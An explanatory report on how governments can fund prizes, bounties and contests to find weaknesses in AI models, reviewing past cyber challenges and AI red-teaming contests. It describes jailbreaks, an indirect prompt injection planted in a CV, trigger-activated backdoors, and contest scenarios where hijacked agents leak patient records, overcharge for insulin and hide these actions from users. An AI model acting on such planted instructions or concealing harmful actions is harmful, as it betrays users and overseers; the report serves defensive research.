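# Designing public prizes and grants that find weaknesses in AI models

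## What counts as an AI vulnerability, and the ways to pay for finding one

Governments pay outside researchers to look for weaknesses in AI models. A weakness is a way to make a chatbot, or an AI agent that acts through tools such as email and code, do something its developer or operator meant to prevent. The funding methods, which include prizes, bounties, grants and contracts, are older than the models. But these weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs in ways that change how a sponsor should describe, check and pay for them.

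### Definition and examples

An AI vulnerability is a repeatable way to make an AI model or agent break a rule it ought to keep, or a hidden defect that allows this. The field has not settled on terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, uses the broad term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It reserves "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A public programme needs to add repeatability to this definition of "flaw", because a sponsor cannot check a strange answer that nobody can reproduce. A finding, the unit a bounty pays for, is one reported vulnerability with the evidence another person needs to reproduce it. Red teaming is the search for vulnerabilities by attacking a system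 as an adversary would, with the permission of its owner or the programme's sponsor.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct attack intended to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but do so when the user rewords the request.

An attacker can also hijack an agent without interacting with it directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that scores CVs for recruiters. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview, and the model treats the line as an order. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the harmful instruction arrives in material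 the agent reads.

A backdoor is hidden behavior in the model itself, planted by someone who controls part of the training data or supplies the finished model. It makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes code with a security hole. NIST notes that the signal must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to find the backdoor. NIST also notes that researchers have found backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

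### How a weak model differs from a buggy program

The CV trick resembles SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by writing queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it is given, including both the instructions and the CV, and David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

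Attacks on models also succeed only some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest on hijacking agents, in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 13 models and 8.5% against the least resistant. Success depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to figures VentureBeat took from the safety document Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, all 200 injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, twenty would be enough for a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.822²⁰ ≈ 0.98). The much slower climb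 suggests that some combinations of attack and task fail almost every time while others succeed quickly. Beyond the fact that an attack worked, a judge therefore needs to know how many attempts were made, in what setting, and with which safeguards on.

A jailbreak submission also needs to be compared with asking for the same thing plainly, because models sometimes answer undisguised harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a cross-industry test, records unsafe responses to 11.08% of undisguised harmful prompts and 18.65% of prompts carrying a jailbreak. For three of the models, the jailbreak lowered the rate. If a model would have answered the plain request anyway, the submission exposes a gap in what the model refuses, but the jailbreak itself adds nothing.

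Fixing an AI vulnerability is also less clear-cut than patching a known line of code. A developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what an agent may do with its tools, but a later version can bring the weakness back. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models for the research group FAR.AI with combinations of publicly known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Expert testers found ten jailbreaks that were universal for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found at least as many in the newer model.

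Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put the same 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models using the same two families of automated attack. Confirmed jailbreaks fell from 5.76% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Franco changed the attacking model before the last round, so part of the rise may reflect a better attacker. But Anthropic also reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. The longer trend is probably downward. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates against the newer ones. Since a new version may still be easier to jailbreak than the one before it, a sponsor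 can require every finding to include a version number and a date.

Specialists disagree about whether such weaknesses belong to the model. NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues in a developer post that a model which leaks training data under clever questioning is behaving as expected, and that the fix belongs in the surrounding system. Minutes of the CVE Board, which helps run the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, record an AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models they use. That view fits the CV case well, since the recruiter's software determines what the model can approve, but it fits a jailbreak for weapons instructions poorly and a planted backdoor hardly at all. Where a flaw is judged to lie determines who receives the report and who has to act on it. *Position* (2024), a paper on how poorly established disclosure practice fits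 AI, lists ownership of the flaw among the problems that still need research.

### Finding flaws with AI, and finding flaws in AI

Using AI to find bugs in ordinary software is a different activity with a similar name. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch flaws in other software without human help. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, maintainers and vendors said that as such tools spread, reports increase, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and the hard work shifts from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* responds to the same pressure and is aimed at AI companies that may discover software flaws faster than existing procedures can handle them.

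Some of this experience transfers directly. Any programme open to the public needs triage, which means checking each report for validity, duplication and severity, and its organisers should expect a good share of the reports to be machine-generated. One speaker called for stronger rewards for fixes, alongside rewards for discoveries, and this applies to AI models too.

Scoring methods from software security contests transfer badly to AI models. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) describes the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran on software filled with planted flaws, so that the organisers knew what there was to find. Referees could run each exploit and each patch, and they penalised any patch that disrupted the service. Organisers can plant a backdoor in a model, but nobody knows beforehand how many jailbreaks will work on it. Judges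 may also disagree about whether a single attack succeeded. Franco gave the same 6,840 apparent successes to five AI judges from different companies; the strictest called 20% of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. Retraining a model to refuse more dangerous requests may also make it refuse more innocent ones, and there would be no crash to show that the repair went too far.

### Who bears the risk, and when the money moves

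The instruments differ mainly in who loses out when a search turns up nothing.

| Instrument | What the sponsor pays for | When it pays | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Meeting a goal stated in advance | Only on success | Entrants |
| Contest | The best-ranked entries by a deadline | After the ranking | Entrants who do not place; the sponsor too, if the best entry is poor |
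| Bounty | Each valid finding, usually by severity | After each finding passes triage | Researchers, who search unpaid; the sponsor cannot be sure of the total bill |
| Grant | Research, whatever the result | Before or during the work | The sponsor |
| Contract | Agreed work from a chosen supplier | On agreed terms | The supplier for doing the work; the sponsor for whether it finds anything |

Programmes mix upfront funding with prizes. DARPA gave each of the seven Cyber Grand Challenge finalists $750,000 to build a system before they competed for a $2 million first prize, which moved part of the entrants' risk back to the government. Crawford and Wulkan say a main attraction of prizes for agencies is that entrants take on the risk, but concede that this may put some entrants off.

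### Why public money might be needed

Developers already pay for findings, so the case for public spending depends on what they leave out. A company that runs a bounty also sets its scope, meaning the systems, behaviours and methods for which it will accept findings. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies named AI weaknesses, nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies the vendor's model, but only three out of eleven accepted jailbreaks. These counts are small, and only 8% of companies that make models lacked a reporting channel, a much lower share than among other vendors. Even so, vendors seem more willing to accept reports of weaknesses that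 could harm them directly.

Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly on the ground that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is reasonable as far as the security of Google's other customers is concerned, but if the session produces help with a weapon, the victims are neither Google nor the user. A bounty budget based on the company's expected losses will not account for harm to them. Piao and colleagues also found that vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical weaknesses, while most recorded incidents involved harmful content.

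Some weaknesses affect models from several firms. In the contest on hijacking agents, Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, though they warn that entrants who reused a successful attack on other models may have inflated the overlap. Each developer has reason to pay for the part of such a discovery that protects its own product, but nobody is obviously responsible for the rest. Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the owner first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, is laborious when there are many owners. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company. A public body could take on this handoff of findings to the people who can use them.

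A public sponsor cannot waive a company's terms of use, so researchers still need the company to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules (a "safe harbour"). Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't.

A harder objection is that finding more vulnerabilities may not be what is needed. Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that their toolkit could find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for about $58 and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. They also judged that public defences already in use at other companies would have prevented these jailbreaks. Paying the public to find more of them would have little additionality, meaning that it would achieve little that would not have happened anyway. Pressing the developer to install the known defences would do more. The same tests found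 no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Franco's adaptive attacks, which rewrite themselves after each refusal, did get harmful answers from Fable 5 on some individual requests. Public money is better spent on models like these that resist the cheap methods, and on backdoors and shared weaknesses that no single company has much reason to look for.

### The legal basis and scale of US federal prizes

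The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave all US federal agencies broad power to run prize competitions, either to further their missions or, as Crawford and Wulkan describe it, to pursue fields where the private sector lacked incentive. AI weaknesses that developers decline to pay for fit the second purpose well.

Crawford and Wulkan, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 814 federal competitions from 2010 to 2020, which together offered about $243 million in prizes. Federal research and development spending over the same years was about $1.3 trillion. Seventy-one of the competitions concerned AI and offered a total of $21 million, more than four-fifths of it from 2018 onwards. The prize totals are amounts offered and exclude the cost of running the competitions, and the government archive used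 for the count is incomplete.

Competitions have become more common since. A later CSET count found 607 from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 100 a year, compared with 74 a year in the earlier period. Both counts include 2020, so adding them would count that year twice. CSET researchers identified 129 competitions in 2024. Of these, 27 were on AI or cybersecurity, with awards of $36.1 million, which the researchers compared with 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. That comparison probably overstates the growth, because the 2020 figures match the ones Crawford and Wulkan gave for AI alone. CSET's claim that such competitions rarely fail should also be read with caution, because CSET treats a competition without a winner as a useful benchmark, and hardly any could fail by that standard.

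Agencies have mostly used prizes to get things made. Of the 814 competitions, 235 sought software and 202 sought ideas. In 2021, Crawford and Wulkan were still urging agencies to hold more competitions on AI safety and security.

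## What past cyber challenges delivered

Four earlier US government programmes show what prizes and bounties have delivered, though all four dealt with ordinary software or hardware rather than AI models. Hack the Pentagon, a bounty on military websites, cost about $1,100 for each valid flaw. A second bounty, FETT, produced only ten findings but gave DARPA useful evidence that its new processors were hard to break into. The Cyber Grand Challenge and AIxCC were much larger contests. They were an expensive way to find bugs, but they mainly produced software that finds bugs and people who know how to build it.

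### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. Each team's cyber reasoning system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them against opponents and patch its own copies. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* programme page, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's public archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

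After an audit of the scores, DARPA (2016) confirmed that the winner was Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, and Xandra won the $1 million second prize with 262,036. Communications of the ACM reported that the seven systems wrote 421 pieces of security software. One system found a flaw that automated tools had missed so often that researchers had published papers asking why.

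Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016) put DARPA's spending at $55 million. Prizes in the final came to nearly $4 million, and the seven finalists received $5.25 million in development money. Together, these payments made up only about a sixth of the total, so a sponsor that budgets for little beyond prizes will run badly short.

It is harder to establish which results were used afterwards. DARPA hoped for expert-level analysis and repair of software at machine speed across whole enterprises, a lasting research community, and a public recording of the contest. The recording exists, and the community lasted. The team Shellphish reached both the 2016 final and the AIxCC final nine years later, and Tyler Nighswander, who was on the winning team in 2016, spoke for the third-placed AIxCC team in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) podcast. ForAllSecure later sold a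 testing tool under the Mayhem name.

But machines were not routinely repairing large organisations' software by 2023, when DARPA launched a second contest with much the same aim. One likely obstacle was that the 2016 systems worked on programs the organisers had built for DECREE, the contest's operating system. The systems' makers had to adapt them before they could work on real software.

### Two bounties on government systems

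Hack the Pentagon, the US federal government's first bug bounty, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. The Department of Defense hired HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, and let vetted researchers attack some of its public websites. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. According to the department, 1,410 participants sent in 1,189 reports, of which 138, or about one in nine, described valid flaws that were not duplicates. HackerOne's platform helped sort the reports, which the department said normally takes hundreds of hours.

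The Hack the Pentagon contract cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the researchers. Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites* reported payments of $100 to $15,000 to 117 people. The contract cost $1,087 for each of the 138 flaws, but researchers received an average of only about $540 per flaw, which suggests that most of the findings were minor.

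The US Digital Service (USDS), the government technology unit behind the programme, compared the $150,000 contract price with an estimated $1 million for a similar audit by an outside firm. That audit is hypothetical, and the estimate is the department's own. The contract price also excludes the cost of the officials who held daily calls during the bounty and the team that stood by to fix flaws as they came in. The result was still good. USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the department fixed all of these flaws, which its earlier penetration tests had missed.

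Much of this success depended on the department's control of the websites. It could authorise the attacks and make the repairs itself, which no government can do for a company's chatbot.

DARPA's FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering) bounty ran from July to October 2020. It tested processors that several research teams were designing to block common attacks even when the software running on them was vulnerable. DARPA and the security company Synack gave researchers remote access to emulated versions of these processors, loaded with deliberately vulnerable applications. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten valid flaws, seven critical and three of high severity, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). The design teams fixed four during the bounty, though DARPA's FETT website gives the number as three. DARPA's announcement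 of the results did not include the bounty's cost, so its price can't be compared with Hack the Pentagon's.

DARPA used FETT to test a defence, so a low count of flaws was a good result as long as the attackers tried hard. They spent about 1,300 hours per flaw, which suggests that they did. The same rate would be poor for a programme meant only to collect flaws. The designers also learned where to look for weaknesses. Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, its firmware and the operating system interact. Most reports came from applications the researchers devised themselves rather than those DARPA supplied.

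Several hundred researchers tried for three months to break the processors and mostly failed. DARPA's statement that the bounty "proves" the processors can thwart sophisticated attacks goes further than this result. DARPA (2021) later released the testing platform as open source, so other hardware designers could run the same kind of trial.

### How AIxCC worked

When DARPA returned to automated repair in 2023, language models could read and write code. AIxCC, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H, tested new cyber reasoning systems on real open-source software. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that included organisers and finalists. It reports that a semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 entrants to seven.

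The prizes came to $29.5 million. DARPA first gave seven small firms $1 million each to develop a system, then gave the seven finalists $2 million each. The top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, 2024). DARPA had therefore promised more than two-thirds of the money before the final began. To accept prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source afterwards.

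The organisers copied real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and the data-transfer tool curl, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old bugs, so that no language model could have seen the answers in its training data. For one task they added a whole new protocol handler to curl, as the project's maintainer describes in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a system had to search an entire codebase. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had to find any flaw the change had introduced or exposed. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether a system could find real ones.

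Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted only if some input could trigger a crash through a "harness", a small program that passes data to the code under test. This let the organisers check most claims by running the code, but it excluded any flaw the supplied harnesses could not reach.

Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits for the scored round. The round ran for about 143 hours, and nobody could touch the systems while it ran. The organisers had held three unscored rehearsals from April to June 2025, each larger than the last. Systems earned points for proving flaws and more for patching them, and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

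### Reconciling the counts

Together, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. When DARPA announced these results in August 2025, it gave the total number of planted flaws as 70, which made the shares 77% and 61%. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The older total still appears in the award ceremony slides (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) and in DARPA's September 2025 podcast. Zhang and colleagues also list 63, so the higher percentages are the ones to use.

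DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), contains another error. It says that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. Their systems patched 80% of the 54 planted flaws they found, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws.

The same confusion affects the comparison with the semifinal. DARPA (2024) reported that systems in that round found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, which is 37% and 25% of the 59 that the organisers had planted. The share found more than doubled in a year, but the share of found flaws that were patched rose only from 68% to 80%. The two rounds also used mostly different software, and in the semifinal a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, so part of the improvement may come from the change of task.

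Because the challenges used real code, the systems also turned up flaws that nobody had planted. All seven teams found at least one. For these the sources disagree about the number itself:

| Count of real flaws | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | DARPA, August 2025 | First announcement: 6 in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches |
| 25 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, counted with access to the organisers' database |
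| 27 | Woeste | Candidate issues that outside engineers reproduced after the contest |

The last count comes from *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste, a staff member of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to the affected projects. The fund hired a security firm, Ada Logics, to confirm each issue before anyone contacted a maintainer. All 27 were reproducible, but some were not security flaws by the projects' own standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a file, so they don't treat an exception as a vulnerability. Code changes had already removed other issues by the time Ada Logics tested them, and an existing testing service had found one earlier.

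The best available count of distinct real flaws is therefore 25, since the 27 are candidates. The number that were new, still present and serious enough for a maintainer to care about must be lower than 27, but Woeste does not give it. A sponsor that wants this number would have to ask for it in advance, because neither a contest's scoreboard nor a reproduction test will provide it.

### What ordinary fuzzing would have found

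Many of the planted flaws could be found without AI. Fuzzing, a long-established technique, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Nearly all the finalists ran fuzzers alongside their language models. To measure what fuzzing could find by itself, Zhang and colleagues ran many fuzzers in parallel on the final's challenges, sharing useful inputs among them. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and did much better on programs written in C (30 of 40) than in Java (4 of 23).

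The finalists found 22 flaws that parallel fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Given the total of 54, this implies that they also missed two that plain fuzzing could find. The 22 are a better measure of what language models contributed than the 54. Fifteen of them came from challenges that gave the system a recent code change, and so a rough idea of where to look. Some of the others could be reached only through inputs with a strict format, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet. Fuzzing's random changes usually break such a file before it reaches the vulnerable code, but a language model can work out the format from the source code and write a valid file.

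The baseline is approximate. Zhang and colleagues ran each technique three times and combined the results, and longer runs or different fuzzers might have found more. The 34 still means that "86% found" overstates what the new systems added to existing tools. It does not mean that half the contest was wasted, because the organisers had deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

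Patching shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested two basic patching agents on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions and manually discarded patches that only appeared to work. Together, the agents fixed 36 of the 63 flaws. The finalists fixed 43, including 16 that neither agent could fix, but missed nine that the agents fixed.

Organisers could have made this comparison during the contest by entering their own baseline systems alongside the teams, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for future contests. In a contest on AI models, published jailbreak methods could serve as the baselines.

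### Why the scores were so far apart

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the 219.4 scored by second-placed Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. Theori came third with 210.7, and Lacrosse came last of the seven teams with 9.6. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the highest and lowest scores differed by less than 11%.

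Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from how well each system kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, then stopped making progress after the third and fourth phases. A Wireshark challenge probably triggered this, because building all its parts took about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered.

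Ordinary programming errors did similar damage elsewhere. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. But it lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches, and it finished sixth. Even the winner failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI.

One reason for some caution about this explanation is that Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, also directed the study. Teams also chose which operating data to upload, so the causes of particular crashes are partly guesswork, and nobody has tested the techniques separately under equal conditions. But the scoring record shows when each system stopped earning points, and several losing teams gave similar explanations in their post-mortems.

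More money for computing would probably not have changed the outcome. Together the finalists spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them in the scored round. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits, while five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credits. Three rehearsals helped teams and organisers catch faults in advance, but did not prevent severe failures at full scale.

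A score that rewards stability is reasonable for a sponsor that wants tools able to run unattended, but it is a poor measure of which technique finds the most flaws. A sponsor that wants to identify that technique would do better to let teams restart a crashed system, or to run each challenge separately so that one failure cannot affect the rest. Zhang and colleagues also want future contests to log what each system tried and why, since AIxCC collected its data mainly for live monitoring and scoring.

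### The $152 task and the million-dollar bug

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, which it said can pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a single flaw could count as several tasks, because Carney's slides define a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct assessment of a bug report, or a "bundle" linking these together.

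The slides also give the total behind the average: $359,000 for computing and language models in the final. At $152 each, that implies about 2,360 successes. The submissions that Zhang and colleagues tabulate come to only about 590 once duplicates are out. Repeats probably explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The cost looks very different depending on what one divides by:

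| Money counted | Divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| $359,000 in running costs | About 2,360 successful tasks | $152 |
| $359,000 in running costs | About 590 submissions without duplicates | About $610 |
| $359,000 in running costs | 79 distinct flaws (54 planted, 25 real) | About $4,500 |
| $29.5 million in prizes | 25 real flaws | About $1.2 million |

The first three rows cover only the cost of running finished systems in one round. They leave out the prizes, the teams' two years of engineering, the organisers' work on the challenges, the rehearsals, and the checking that Ada Logics did afterwards. DARPA compared this running cost with bounty payments, which have to be large enough to cover all of a researcher's searching, including the searches that find nothing.

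The $1.2 million per bug is also incomplete, because it counts only prizes and not the organisers' other costs. Even so, it is about a thousand times what Hack the Pentagon cost per flaw. AIxCC would be a poor choice if the only aim were to find 25 bugs, although a bug in software as widely used as curl may matter far more than one on a single military website.

DARPA also wanted to seed new companies, draw people into the field, encourage open-source projects to adopt AI tools, and produce software fit for real use, according to its guide to the final. By those standards the prize achieved a good deal. All seven finalists released their systems, and DARPA has published the scoring software and a viewer for the challenges. The contest also showed that machines could patch real code, in 45 minutes on average. Several teams have since used their systems to find flaws in other projects, which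 brings the average cost per flaw below what it was for the first 25.

The AIxCC finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in early 2026, when models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became strikingly good at finding and repairing bugs. A government that repeated AIxCC now would be paying to prove that AI can do this, which is already known. But Zhang and colleagues expect the methods for combining fuzzers with language models to remain useful with stronger models, which still hallucinate and give different answers to the same question.

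## What contests on AI models have found

Contests on AI models are an efficient way to collect successful attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, gathered about 70,000 in two contests, for roughly $3 in prize money per attack. Contests have less often found a new kind of weakness, and they have rarely shown that anyone fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

### The DEF CON exercises and the ARIA pilot

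The first large public contest on AI models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House backing. Three non-profit groups organised it, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the prize was a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation, show demographic bias or claim to be sentient.

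The 2,244 contestants made 2,702 submissions. According to ITPro Today's summary, the organizers concluded that it was rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules and very easy to make them state falsehoods. Contestants had under an hour each and averaged little more than one submission, so the results show what a casual user can do rather than what a determined attacker can. Gray Swan ran its first contest a year later and gave entrants more time. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day.

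At DEF CON 2024, the organisers switched from one-off prompts against many models to reports of flaws in a single model (CSET, *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). The model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, ran with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers described what OLMo was for and how well it performed, deliberately made these claims impossibly ambitious, and paid for evidence that the model fell short of them. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

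The judges sent most reports back. A typical report contained a single prompt that had worked. Any language model fails some of the time, so one failure didn't show a systematic flaw. On the first day the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples, in addition to $500 for systematic failures. By the end of that day they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because so many had come in. A security engineer who started with single jailbreaks learned to document systematic ones and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

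The 2024 exercise led to changes, mostly to documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the Allen Institute amended the description to rule out that use. Other documentation, which participants had not seen, already ruled it out. While checking reports, the judges found that WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Some of the successful attacks were therefore partly due to how the organisers had joined the two systems.

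The third early exercise was the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped to run the 2023 exercise, opened the pilot to any adult US resident. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models break the rules of three mock services: a meal planner that should not give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser that should not make factual errors, and a film guide that should not reveal spoilers. Such rules are suitable for members of the public to test because breaking them hurts nobody.

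Humane Intelligence then invited the 30 highest scorers to an in-person exercise at a security conference that October, where they attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. Kennedy and colleagues explain how both events worked but give no success rates, and the US government did not publish its report on the second event. The pilot showed that a public agency can recruit testers nationally and identify the most skilled, but outsiders learned little about the models.

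### The 2025 contest on AI agents

In March 2025 Gray Swan opened a month-long contest with much more money and a more demanding target. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules and an outcome the agent was supposed to prevent. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant had to obtain another patient's record. In a second, the agent sold medicines, and the entrant had to make it charge ten times the legal price for insulin.

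The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, including some not yet released. Gray Swan hid the models' names and added new scenarios every week. AI judges gave an instant verdict on each submission. Experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, calibrated those judges. Entrants could appeal a verdict to a human.

The $171,800 pool rewarded several things at once. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest's rules page, divides it as follows:

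| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes | $86,000 |
| A share for every success | $45,000 |
| First to beat a model in all of a wave's scenarios | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that an agent refused | $10,000 |
| First successes by newcomers | $5,000 |

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed in every type of scenario. Attacks through material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks by a user talking to it. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than 3.4% probably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and one session could include many attempts.

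Gray Swan's prize money works out at about $2.80 per success, while Hack the Pentagon cost roughly $1,100 per valid flaw. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Pentagon paid once for each distinct flaw, while Gray Swan counted one success for each combination of person, model and scenario. An entrant with one good method could score hundreds of times, and other entrants could score with the same method.

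The top five entrants in Gray Swan's final ranking tied at 924 successes, which is 21 times the number of scenarios. They had probably beaten every model open to them in every scenario, and only speed separated them. A contest can't measure how good its best entrants are once they can finish it. The top ten together earned about $53,700, nearly a third of the prize pool.

The collection of attacks was the contest's most lasting result. The organisers tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt made a model misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attempts made most models misbehave in nearly all of them. These rates overstate what a newcomer could do, because the attacks had already worked on at least one model. But the collection gave the organisers a difficult test for future models, which they planned to keep private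 so that developers could not train on it.

### The hijacking contest and its successors

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran the contest described earlier, which was limited to hijacking AI agents and had success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, succeeded 8,648 times and shared a prize pool of only $40,000.

The success test was stricter than in the spring. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and then send its user a reply that gave no sign of it. In most scenarios, software checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply. The rates still overstate the danger in ordinary use, because entrants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this.

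The contest was informative as a ranking of models. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled the order in which each entrant saw them, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Every model failed at least once, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of 37.

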